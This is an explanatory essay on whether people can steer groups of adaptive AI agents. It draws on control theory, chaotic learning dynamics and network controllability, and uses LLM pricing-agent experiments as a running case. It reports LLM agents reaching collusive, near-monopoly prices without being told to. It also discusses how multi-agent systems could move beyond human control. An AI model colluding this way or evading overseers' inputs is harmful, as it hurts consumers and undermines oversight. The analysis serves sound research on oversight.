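# Can humans steer systems of AI agents that adapt to one another?

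## What it means to control a group of agents that adapt to one another

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in the same environment and whose actions affect one another's results. In many such systems, the programs also learn from those results and change their behaviour, so each program's environment changes as the others learn. Whether people can steer such a group is a question for control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to influence a system through chosen inputs. AI safety researchers now ask this question about agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

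### A market with two pricing agents

Economists have closely studied one small case, pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms each used an LLM agent to set prices. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period both agents set a price, a formula simulating customer demand determined how much each firm sold, and each agent then received both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The prompt for the next period contained this data for the last 100 periods, plus the "plans and insights" that the agent had written for its own later use. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

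Fish and colleagues ran this 42 times with GPT-4, using one wording of the instructions in half the runs and another in the other half. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, where neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. With one wording, profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. The finding also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

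The *state* of a system is the information that, together with future inputs, determines how it will evolve (or the odds of each way it could evolve, since LLMs pick their words partly at random). In this market, the state includes 200 prices, two for each of 100 periods, from which sales and profits can be calculated. It also includes both agents' notes. Fish and colleagues showed that prices alone leave out part of the state. They reset runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and left the market history unchanged. This led to substantially higher prices.

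An *input* is a quantity the controller can set to act on the system. A firm can rewrite its agent's instructions, and many commercial pricing tools let it set a minimum and a maximum price. A government might use a tax. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. An *adaptive agent* is one whose policy or memory changes with experience, through either retraining or text kept in its context. The GPT-4 agents adapted only through text, since nobody retrained the model between periods.

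*Human mediation* means that a person must see, approve or pass on something before one agent's behaviour can affect another's. The experiment had no human mediation, but some commercial designs include it. For example, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mentions vendors' blueprints in which a merchant's agent prepares a price change and an operator approves it.

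The same work shows that how such an agent sets prices depends on the agent it faces. Agents that set a price every period, based on a raw history that included the rival's prices, could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Agents that only periodically issued a probability distribution over prices, based on a summary of their own past profits, drifted towards the competitive level. Mixed pairs sometimes never settled, with one agent posting a high price and the other repeatedly undercutting it. So a firm may know its own model and prompt thoroughly and still be unable to predict its prices, because they depend on a rival's set-up that it cannot see.

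### Controllable, stabilisable, and what people usually want

Control theorists call a system *controllable* if some choice of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) illustrates this with a stick balanced on a palm. The state is the horizontal position *x* and velocity of the stick's top, and the only input is the hand's position *u*. When the stick is nearly upright, its top accelerates sideways at (g/L)(x − u), where L is the stick's length and g is gravitational acceleration. Moving the hand therefore changes the top's velocity, which changes its position, so a single input affects both.

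*Stabilisable* is a weaker property, which means that the inputs can keep the system from diverging, even if they cannot bring it to every state. A *mode* is an independent pattern of motion of the whole system, and an unstable mode grows unless something corrects it. A system is stabilisable when the inputs can act on all its unstable modes, so that any mode they cannot act on dies away on its own. This would often be enough for the overseer of a market, since hardly anyone needs to set each seller's price to an arbitrary value.

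Both properties differ from predictability. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't change it, while a person can balance a stick by correcting it from moment to moment, without a long-range forecast. So if the agents' learning were chaotic, with tiny differences growing until long-range forecasts fail, that would not settle whether humans can control them.

Switching a system off is also much easier than steering it, because it takes only one input and has one target state. A firm that can still set prices by hand can always turn its agent off, but that doesn't give anyone a way to get better prices from the agents while they run.

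Keeping a system within safe bounds is different from being able to steer it to a chosen state. A binding price cap keeps prices under a limit whatever the agents do, without controlling where they end up below it. Controllability, in turn, does not guarantee safe bounds. Its definition covers only the start and the destination, so the system may pass through unwanted states on the way and need not stay at the destination.

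In ordinary speech, "control" has a looser meaning than any of these. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control is relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goal. By that definition, the owners of the two firms in the GPT-4 market are largely in control, because they asked for profit and got it, but a competition authority that wants low prices is not in control of the same market. We therefore can't say whether humans can steer a group of agents without specifying which humans, with what goal and through which inputs.

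### Three counts that share the name "dimension"

The *state dimension* is the length of the state. For the two pricing agents, it is 200 plus the length needed to represent their notes. For a language model, the length is not fixed. *When control meets large language models* (2026) treats the state as the whole sequence of tokens (word fragments) so far, and the input as extra tokens that a controller inserts.

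The *number of independent inputs* is how many quantities the controller can set separately. Two taxes that always rise and fall together count as one input.

The *attractor dimension* is the number of independent directions in which a system keeps moving once the effects of its starting point have faded. It is often much smaller than the state dimension. If the two agents settle on constant prices and stop revising their notes, the attractor dimension is zero, even though the state still has more than 200 entries. It can be large only if many parts of the system keep moving in ways that cannot be derived from one another.

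The claim is that people will eventually lose control of adaptive agents as the agents multiply and respond to each other without human mediation. The argument is that the state dimension grows, and the attractor dimension may grow with it, while people still have only a few independent inputs, so the group eventually moves in more ways than they can influence. The state dimension does grow, because every new agent adds its own memory. Whether the attractor dimension grows has to be checked case by case. But even if either dimension exceeds the number of independent inputs, that alone does not show that people have lost control.

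Liu and Barabási's review includes two networks that each have three members and one input, but only one of them is controllable. In a chain, the input acts on the first member, the first acts on the second, and the second acts on the third. The input can steer all three. In a star, the input acts on a hub *x*₁, which acts on two leaves *x*₂ and *x*₃ with strengths *a* and *b*. The leaves change at the rates a·x₁ and b·x₁, so the combination b·x₂ − a·x₃ changes at the rate ba·x₁ − ab·x₁, which is zero. The star is not controllable because this combination keeps its starting value whatever the controller does.

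A small change to the star shows the difference between controllable and stabilisable. If each leaf also decays towards zero at the same rate, the hub still cannot steer the combination, but the combination now fades by itself, so the system is stabilisable. If both leaves instead grow at a common rate, the combination grows too, and no input to the hub can stop it. The dimensions are the same in all these cases, but stabilisability depends on whether the inputs reach the modes that grow. A government with one tax on all sellers is in roughly the hub's position, though real sellers do not follow linear equations. It can move prices together but has little control over the gap between two sellers who respond to the tax alike, which is a problem only if the gap tends to widen.

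Liu and Barabási list three prerequisites for controlling a complex system: an accurate map of who affects whom, a quantitative description of how each part behaves, and the ability to influence some chosen parts. They note that for most complex systems at least some of the necessary knowledge is missing. This knowledge is harder to get when agents adapt, because the way they respond keeps changing while the controller is trying to describe it.

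### Where the concern comes from

Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on multi-agent AI. They describe seven factors that can make groups of agents fail, and argue that making each agent safe is not enough to make the group safe. Agents that faithfully serve their own principals can still come into conflict if those principals want different things, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network.

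Hammond and colleagues come closest to the question of control when they discuss "destabilising dynamics". In a system of agents with fixed policies, only the agents' actions and the environment change. If the agents adapt, their learning algorithms also change their strategies. Hammond and colleagues say this can lead to, among other things, feedback loops, cycles and abrupt shifts after small outside changes. They add that human mediation may disappear because competition favours agents that adapt while deployed and act faster than their overseers. They also report that most work had studied small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of early 2025.

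Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that none of the parts shows individually, as when termites build a mound. The worry is that a group of AI agents might acquire capabilities or goals in this way. Hammond and colleagues call such discussions "necessarily quite speculative" and offer a case study for every factor except this one. In its call for research proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for tools to oversee agents that adapt to each other, but warns that it expects results informative about advanced systems to be hard to get.

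*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, addresses a more practical version of the problem. It describes how failures can arise when agents from different organisations interact in ways that no single organisation's controls cover. In control terms, the inputs exist but different people control them. Each pricing firm, for example, can rewrite its own agent's prompt but not the other's.

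Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, relies too much on tests of particular models and should adopt formal control theory to get guarantees that generalise. Perrier models two interacting AI systems with a pair of equations in which the change in each system's state depends on both systems' states and inputs, and on random noise. Because each system has its own objective, the solution to look for is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither system can gain by changing only its own policy. A designer could then try to move that equilibrium by changing the systems' objectives, the information they exchange, or the actions available to them.

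The obvious objection is that modern models have billions of parameters and behave nonlinearly. Perrier replies that control theory has methods for uncertain and partly modelled systems, and that approximate models can still give useful safety bounds. That seems right as a defence of the general approach, but the approach does not yet offer much for groups of agents. Perrier's worked example is a single system with linear equations and Gaussian noise, and Perrier grants that the equations for the coupled pair may be intractable.

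Later work went further with single agents. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) combine an agent's memory, adjustable parameters, current strategy and goals with the physical system it acts on in one enlarged state. They derive stability conditions that relate how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches strategy and how long its decisions take. But their model treats signals from other agents as outside inputs, so the other agents do not react. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a review of control-theoretic work on LLM agents, finds the same gap in the research it covers, which analyses one agent's loop and does not explain how controlled agents interact.

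### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, but small differences in the assumptions can reverse the result. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that, in one simple two-seller market, some learning agents minimise regret (over time they do about as well as the best single fixed price would have done) and still reach arbitrarily high prices against each other. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that, in a different simple market, agents that meet a stricter standard of regret end up with almost no profit. Neither proof establishes what software real sellers use.

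Researchers can use a simulation to measure how often something happens in a market they have fully specified. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that one family of learning algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and that in 36% of simulations the agents had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. The 36% applies to that algorithm in a market with two identical firms, constant costs and a fixed demand formula, so it is not an estimate of how common collusion is among real sellers.

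Experiments with LLM agents test models that firms can buy, and the experimenter can rewind a run and change one thing, as Fish and colleagues did with the planted sentence. This gives good evidence about causes within the set-up tested, but the findings may not hold in others. Bichler and colleagues, for example, saw the result reverse when they used a different interface. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In that experiment, people chose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm that could sustain collusion with copies of itself. Prices fell below those in a human-only market, and people who kept manual control often undercut the algorithm's users.

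Field records come from markets where real money is at stake. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with just two competitors. Margins rose where both had switched to pricing software and did not change where only one had. We would expect this pattern if the effect came from the two programs responding to each other. But outsiders see only the prices, not the policies or memories behind them, and firms choose when to adopt the software for their own reasons. Such records also could not show that a market was uncontrollable, because that depends on inputs nobody tried.

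## How mutual adaptation produces motion in many dimensions

When agents adapt to each other, their memories, their policies and the environment they act on all change as parts of one system. Most research on when this raises the attractor dimension uses simulated games, where the researchers know every rule of play and of learning.

### Building the joint state

Take two agents with fixed policies and no memory. At each step t, agent i observes the environment e(t), and its policy πᵢ gives the action aᵢ(t) = πᵢ(e(t)). The environment then changes by some rule F, which depends on both actions and on the human controller's input u(t):

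e(t+1) = F(e(t), a₁(t), a₂(t), u(t))

Anyone who knows e(t) can work out both actions, so e(t) is the whole state.

Now give each agent a memory mᵢ(t), like the notes that the GPT-4 pricing agents wrote for themselves. The action depends on this memory as well as on e(t), and the agent updates the memory after seeing what happened:

mᵢ(t+1) = Mᵢ(mᵢ(t), aᵢ(t), e(t+1))

The state now has to include both memories. If the agents also retrain, it has to include their policy parameters θᵢ(t) too, the numbers inside a model that determine its policy:

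θᵢ(t+1) = Lᵢ(θᵢ(t), mᵢ(t), aᵢ(t), e(t+1))

The full state is then z = (e, m₁, m₂, θ₁, θ₂). Substituting the actions into the other equations leaves a single rule, z(t+1) = G(z(t), u(t)). If the agents choose partly at random, G gives the probability of each next state.

Parameters that stay constant belong to the rule G, so a language model with frozen weights adds only its text to the state.

If agent 2 ignores agent 1 and everything that agent 1 affects, an analyst can work out agent 2's path first and treat it as a known input to agent 1. When the agents influence each other, directly or through the environment, the analyst has to work out both paths together.

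### Two agents that are each stable alone

Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which two sellers' prices differ from some reference price. At every step, each seller moves a fraction k of the way towards c times the other's value:

x₁(t+1) = (1 − k)·x₁(t) + k·c·x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = (1 − k)·x₂(t) + k·c·x₁(t)

Agent 1 is stable if x₂ is fixed. Its distance from the target c·x₂ is multiplied by 1 − k at every step, so with k = 0.5 it halves. The same is true of agent 2 if x₁ is fixed.

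When both move, the system has two modes, the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. Adding and subtracting the equations shows that each step multiplies the sum by 1 − k + k·c and the difference by 1 − k − k·c. With k = 0.5 and c = 1.4, these factors are 1.2 and −0.2, so the sum grows by 20% a step while the difference soon vanishes. Starting from (1, 0), the pair goes to (0.5, 0.7) and then to (0.74, 0.70), and after 20 steps the sum is 38 times its initial value. With c = −1.4 the factors swap, so the difference grows and the sum vanishes. The agents that a human's inputs reach determine which of the two modes the human can correct.

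The values grow because each agent responds to the other. When c = 1.4, a change of 1 in one agent's price moves the other's target by 1.4, which moves the first agent's target by 1.96. If agent 2 stopped responding to agent 1, both values would shrink toward zero. For k between 0 and 1, the pair is stable whenever c lies between −1 and 1. Slower adaptation doesn't stabilize the pair if c is outside that range. With c = 1.4 and k = 0.1, the sum still grows by 4% a step.

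The example extends to ten agents that each move halfway towards c times the sum of the other nine values. The state has ten entries, whatever c is. With c = 1.4, only one mode grows, the total, because all differences between agents shrink, while with c = −1.4 all ten modes grow. So the number of unstable modes depends on how the agents respond to each other, and it can stay at one no matter how many agents join.

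In these linear equations, motion that starts to grow keeps growing forever. Real agents face limits, since a price can't fall below zero and a probability can't exceed one. Their motion must therefore stay bounded, and it may end in a new resting point, a cycle or chaos.

### Two players learning a random game

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who each had 50 possible moves. They drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random before each run and kept them fixed during the run. A player's strategy is a list of 50 probabilities, one per move. Each list must sum to one, so each player has 49 free numbers and the state of the whole system has 98 dimensions.

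Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it as follows:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff of the move against the other player's current strategy

The probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × score). The rate of forgetting, α, ranges from 0, where all past steps count equally, to 1, where only the latest step counts. β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 the players choose at random, and at high β a small lead in score makes a move very likely. This learning rule is a special case of experience-weighted attraction, which economists use to describe how people learn in laboratory games. Galla and Farmer assumed many rounds of play between updates, so that luck averages out and the learning is deterministic.

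The outcome depended on memory and on how much the players' interests conflicted. Galla and Farmer measured the conflict by the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 Bob loses whatever Alice wins, and at Γ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated. Both strategies settled at a fixed point when Γ was near −1 and memories were short. They typically kept changing, either in a cycle or chaotically, when Γ was near 0 and memories were long. The highest-dimensional chaos appeared with long memories and Γ near −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. In their most extreme example, the probability of a move could be high at one time and as low as 10⁻⁷² at another.

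Using methods from statistical physics, a calculation for games with infinitely many moves gave a boundary between settling and not settling that was close to the one in the simulations. When learning is slow, the boundary depends only on Γ and the ratio α/β. Forgetting (α) moves each player back towards an even mix of moves, while intensity of choice (β) makes the player favour whatever has worked.

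To estimate the attractor dimension, Galla and Farmer let each run continue for 150,000 steps so that the effects of the starting conditions could fade. They then measured the Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which tiny displacements grow or shrink, in 98 independent directions. They ranked the exponents from largest to smallest and added them up until the next one would make the total negative. The dimension is the number of exponents added, plus their total divided by the size of the next exponent. For instance, exponents of 0.3, 0, −0.2 and −0.5 give running totals of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, so the dimension is 3 + 0.1/0.5 = 3.2.

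A fixed point has dimension zero and a simple cycle has dimension one. The dimensions of the chaotic attractors ranged from low to what Galla and Farmer call "very high". The highest estimates are the least certain, because only a small fraction of runs there gave a steady estimate within a million steps, and Galla and Farmer left out the rest.

Galla and Farmer argue that high dimension prevents prediction from past data. On a low-dimensional attractor, an observer can predict what comes next by finding past moments that resembled the present one and seeing what followed. But close matches become exponentially rarer as the dimension D rises. If a match must lie within a tenth of the range in every independent direction, finding one takes very roughly 10^D observations, which is 1,000 for D = 3 and 10²⁰ for D = 20. Galla and Farmer infer that no learning method could do better from past data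 alone. They conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, because every learning algorithm would produce high-dimensional chaos in them.

This argument applies to an observer who has only the record of play. Someone who also knows the payoffs and the learning rule can compute the next steps directly, until small errors in the measured state grow too large. A company that runs all the agents might be in that position, but a regulator who sees only prices would not. The conjecture about all algorithms also goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from simulations of one algorithm. In the journal version, Galla and Farmer (2013) limited their conclusion to "at least for some learning algorithms".

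When small games produced chaos, its dimension tended to rise with the number of moves. Galla and Farmer could not tell whether the dimension approaches a limit or grows without bound. They varied only the number of moves and always used two players, so this result doesn't show what happens when agents are added.

The simulations also show why judging a system by watching it requires care. In the chaotic runs, total payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet stretches, so a calm period did not mean that play had settled. In other runs, the strategies moved irregularly for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

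### Adding players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the model to any number of players, p. If each player has N moves, the state has (N − 1)p dimensions. Each player's payoff depends on everyone's moves, so the payoff tables grow quickly as players are added. Ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion random numbers. Sanders and colleagues therefore simulated at most five players, with only four moves each in the five-player case, and relied on a calculation for larger groups.

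The calculation assumes infinitely many moves. For unrelated payoffs, it gives a stable fixed point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. For players with conflicting interests (Γ below zero), it approaches the same formula as p grows. At α/β = 10, for example, learning would stop settling at around 38 players. Any fixed α/β eventually falls below the threshold, and in this sense the region of stable learning shrinks to nothing as players join.

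The small simulations showed the same trend as the calculation for infinitely many moves, but the match was imperfect. With five players, learning still converged in some cases where the fixed point was unstable according to the calculation. Sanders and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of moves, and with two players the match improved as they added moves.

The comparison between groups of different sizes also depends on how strongly the players react to differences in payoff. When many opponents each spread their play over many moves, a player's own moves have nearly equal expected payoffs. Sanders and colleagues therefore increase the intensity of choice with the number of moves and players, since otherwise the players would barely react to their scores. Their result describes players who become more sensitive to small differences in payoff as the group grows. That may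 be realistic for competitors looking for any advantage, but someone who designs all the agents could make them less sensitive.

Sanders and colleagues say that the attractor dimension tended to rise with the number of players, but they had some numerical problems and chose not to present this evidence. Their work therefore gives much better support for the claim that large groups fail to settle than for the claim that adding players increases the number of independent ways a group moves.

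When players instead have common interests (positively correlated payoffs) and long memories, adding players increases the range of settings with many fixed points, and the starting strategies determine which one the group reaches. In an appendix to the preprint, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) report that chaos was rare in such games, though cycles were common when the correlation was weak. A group that reaches a fixed point stops moving, but an overseer may not know in advance which point that will be, or may dislike it.

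### Games in which learning settles

How far these results apply to real agents depends partly on whether random payoffs resemble real ones. Sanders and colleagues defend random payoffs as the choice that assumes the least beyond the given averages and correlations. Galla and Farmer note that any actual game is a possible draw from their random set, though it need not be a typical one. In a random game, the payoffs of two neighbouring moves are unrelated, whereas in a market a price of $1.00 and a price of $1.01 usually earn about the same. Language-model agents also adapt through text and follow no simple scoring rule, so experiments are needed to find out whether committees of them are as sensitive to small differences.

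General theorems show that learning can fail to converge, but they don't show how common this is. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's rule ignores the other players' payoffs. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that a standard learning process can imitate arbitrary dynamical systems, including the Lorenz equations, the classic example of the "butterfly effect".

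*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that every agent affects every other. In its model, each agent in a network plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours. The agents use Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. The exploration rate T determines how often they try actions that look worse. When learning is slow, T appears in the equations exactly where α/β does in Galla and Farmer's model.

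If every link carries the same pair of payoff tables, Leonte and colleagues prove that play converges to a unique equilibrium from any start whenever

T > δ·ρ

Here δ measures how far the payoffs of two linked agents are from cancelling out, and ρ measures how densely the network is connected. If every agent has d neighbours, ρ equals d. In a ring, ρ is 2 whether there are 200 agents or 2,000. If 200 agents all interact with one another, ρ is 199, so the exploration rate that guarantees convergence is about 100 times higher than in the ring.

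Leonte and colleagues simulated groups of 200 agents, which converged in sparse networks even when exploration was low. They contrast this with the games of Sanders and colleagues, where learning could fail to converge with as few as five players. The condition for convergence is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it does not imply chaos. However, agents that explore more play further from their best responses.

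If each pair's payoffs sum to zero, then δ = 0 and any positive exploration rate is enough, whatever the network. This is compatible with the chaos that Sanders and colleagues found in zero-sum games with three or more players, because payoffs in those games only have to sum to zero across the whole group, not within every pair as Leonte and colleagues require.

One would also expect learning to settle in potential games. In these games, a single function, the potential, rises by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches to a better move. If agents take turns to improve, the potential keeps rising until no agent can improve further. The standard example is a congestion game, in which drivers choose between routes that become slower as more drivers use them.

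This argument can fail if everyone adjusts at once. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) studies a large population of drivers choosing between two routes. Let x be the share on route 1 and b the share at equilibrium. All drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards whichever route was faster in the last round. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the gap x − b by 1 − a·b(1 − b), where a rises with the learning rate and is proportional to the population size. If a·b(1 − b) is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, so the drivers overshoot equilibrium by more each round. They end up in a repeating cycle or in chaos.

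For two equal routes, the threshold is a = 8. In the model's units, the system reaches it at a population of about 800 when the learning rate is 1%, and at about 76 when the rate is 10%. So adding enough agents makes this potential game unstable if they keep learning at the same rate.

When agents choosing between two routes respond strongly to delays, the whole population may end up jumping from one route to the other together. The route in use then carries twice the traffic it would under an even split, so if the cost of a route rises with the fourth power of its traffic, the average cost is 2⁴ = 16 times as high. Unlike in the two-seller example, slower learning would cure the problem. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) objects that the usual proofs of convergence rely on slow learning. These proofs shrink the learning rate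 as the largest possible congestion rises, so agents in a large population hardly respond to the delays they experience.

Even when the two-route game is chaotic, its attractor has dimension at most one, because all drivers learn in the same way and the state is the single number x. Bielawski and colleagues also show that long-run averages stay predictable. The average share on route 1 equals the equilibrium share, and they can calculate average costs without forecasting any particular day. However, the average total cost of congestion is at least as high as at equilibrium, because crowded days raise it more than quiet days lower it.

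Different types of agent do not necessarily add dimensions to the motion either. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of drivers, one learning three times as fast as the other. The state has two entries, but both groups respond to the same difference in cost, so their movements are linked and the system stays on a single curve determined by its starting point. Play converges when the overall learning rate is low and becomes unstable or chaotic as the rate rises, but it never leaves that curve. The movements of the two leaves of the star network are linked in the same way.

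### Holding a chaotic system with small nudges

Even where learning is chaotic, a controller may be able to hold the system on a regular path. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to do this with small, well-timed changes to one adjustable parameter. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* explains that three properties of chaos make this possible. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are regular motions that the system could follow but tends to leave. The system repeatedly comes close to each of these orbits. It is also so sensitive that a tiny push has a large effect.

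The controller picks one of these orbits, waits until the system comes close to it, and nudges the parameter so that the next step lands nearer to the orbit instead of further away. It repeats the nudge whenever the system drifts.

Suppose play in the two-route game is chaotic and each round multiplies a small gap d from equilibrium by −2. A road authority can adjust a toll to move the equilibrium share by a small amount s for one round. The next gap is then −2d + 3s, so choosing s = 2d/3 removes it. If the share on route 1 is one percentage point too high, the authority needs to move the equilibrium by only two thirds of a point. If it had not waited for the share to come close to equilibrium, it would have needed a much larger intervention.

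Ott and colleagues reconstruct what they need from a series of past measurements, so they do not need a model of the system in advance. *Uniformly hyperbolic control theory* (2015) lists experimental applications to turbulent fluids, oscillating chemical reactions and heart tissue, among others.

The method can only hold a system on a motion the system already contains, though, so it does not make the system controllable. If every periodic orbit of a market has high prices, small nudges of this kind will not produce low prices.

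Ott and colleagues name the wait before control begins as an important issue, along with noise. This wait also grows with dimension, for the same reason that close matches in past data become rare. If the system has to come within 1% of the range in every independent direction, the wait is roughly 100 steps when the attractor dimension is one, and 10²⁰ steps when it is ten. The wait depends on the attractor dimension, not the number of entries in the state, so a state with 98 entries need not be a problem if the motion has only two or three independent directions. *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems* (Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues, 1992) extended the method to higher-dimensional systems, but the controller must still correct every direction in which the system would leave the orbit.

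The controller also has to keep up with the system. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that move as fast as the controller can measure and respond, or faster. Its method calculates each correction one or more cycles ahead, which depends on the system's rule staying the same in the meantime. Learning by a fixed formula meets that condition because the formula is already part of the rule G. But if a firm replaced its agent's model, G would change and the controller would have to measure the system again.

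A weaker aim is sometimes enough. *Uniformly hyperbolic control theory* describes "partial control", which keeps a system close to its chaotic set without making it follow a particular path. The corrections can be smaller than the largest disturbances. An overseer could use this to keep a market within its usual range, if everything within that range is acceptable.

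## Theorems on how many inputs a network needs

If a system follows linear equations, a short calculation shows which of its motions a controller's inputs can affect. This calculation gives exact answers for the two sellers who each move their price towards a multiple of the other's.

### The Kalman rank test

A linear system whose state has n entries evolves as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

The matrix A holds the effect of every entry on every other entry, and B shows where the inputs enter. An input u first changes the state by B·u. The agents' responses turn this change into AB·u one step later, A²B·u a step after that, and so on. Over n steps, the controller can therefore produce any combination of the columns of

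[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent. Waiting longer than n steps adds no new directions in which the inputs can move the system. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published this test in the early 1960s. The test assumes that A and B stay constant and that the inputs can be as large as necessary.

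With k = 0.5, each seller's value carries over to the next step with weight 0.5. The other seller's value enters with weight 0.7 in the imitating pair (c = 1.4) and −0.7 in the contrarian pair (c = −1.4). Suppose a regulator sends one instruction that pushes both sellers equally, so B = (1, 1). Then AB is (1.2, 1.2) for the imitating pair and (−0.2, −0.2) for the contrarian pair. Both are multiples of B, so the rank is one and neither pair is controllable. The instruction affects the sum of the two values but not their difference.

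Whether this matters depends on which mode grows. In the imitating pair, the sum grows, but the regulator can bring it to zero in one step with an instruction of −0.6 times the sum's current size. The difference shrinks on its own, so the pair is stabilisable. In the contrarian pair, the difference grows, and no shared instruction can slow it.

If the regulator pushes only seller 1, then B = (1, 0) and AB is (0.5, 0.7) or (0.5, −0.7). Neither is a multiple of B, so both pairs are controllable. The regulator reaches seller 2 through seller 2's reaction to seller 1. Starting from (1, 0), inputs of −1 and then −0.24 bring both sellers to the reference price in two steps, in either pair. The regulator still sets only one number per step, but it gains control of the contrarian pair by acting on one seller instead of two.

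### Counting inputs from the wiring alone

Kalman's test requires every number in A, which nobody has for most real networks. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, avoided this problem by using only the map of who affects whom. They call a network *structurally controllable* if some choice of strengths for the existing links would pass the test. If one choice passes, almost all do, because failing would require an exact coincidence among the strengths, which has probability zero if they are drawn at random.

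A *driver node* is a member of the network on which the controller acts directly. Liu and colleagues proved that the smallest number of driver nodes, each with its own input, is

N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

where N is the number of members and |M*| is the size of a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two links share a starting point and no two share an end point. In a chain of three, both links belong to the matching, so one driver node is enough. In a star with two leaves, both links start at the hub, so the matching has one link and the star needs two driver nodes. A hub with 99 leaves would need 99.

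Liu and colleagues applied the formula to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Members | Share that must be driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Web pages at one university | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Email contacts | 3,188 | 42.6% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
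| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

The share of driver nodes depended mostly on how many links each member had. When Liu and colleagues reshuffled the links but kept each member's number of incoming and outgoing links the same, the number of driver nodes barely changed. Sparse networks with a few very well connected members needed the largest share, and dense networks with evenly spread links needed the smallest. In a large random network, the share is approximately e^(−d/2), where d is the average number of links per member, counting both directions. That is about 5% for six links and 0.7% for ten. So by this measure, adding agents does not in itself make a group harder to control. A market in which thousands of sellers watch only one dominant platform would need thousands of inputs, while one in which they all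 watch each other might need only one.

*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) points out that the formula implicitly assumes a member would keep its value forever if left alone, unless the map includes a link from that member to itself. Few real things behave like this. Proteins degrade, neurons return to a resting level, and a learning agent that discounts old experience drifts back towards its default.

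Once every member has such dynamics of its own, the number of driver nodes in the formula falls to one, because the self-links alone make a complete matching: no two of them share a starting point or an end point. Cowan and colleagues also prove this directly, using a system with no links between members, in which each member decays at a different rate and one input reaches them all. This system passes Kalman's test, so almost every other choice of link strengths passes too. They also show that the input only has to enter at a set of members from which paths lead to all the others.

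In the star, that means the hub. If the two leaves decay at different rates, a controller can push the hub up, wait while the faster-decaying leaf loses more of the effect than the other, and then push the hub back down. This moves the leaves apart. The method fails only if the rates are exactly equal, as in the earlier case.

A single input can also involve connections to many members. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes, the members to which a signal is physically connected. It notes that when every member has a self-link, the matching theorem of Liu and colleagues gives one driver node with a connection to every member of the network. A single tax on all sellers is an input of this kind.

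Cowan and colleagues call their theorem's conclusion, that one input suffices, neither reasonable nor practical for real networks. They use it to argue that structural controllability is the wrong thing to measure. A system can be structurally controllable and still be almost uncontrollable, because some states take extremely large inputs to reach.

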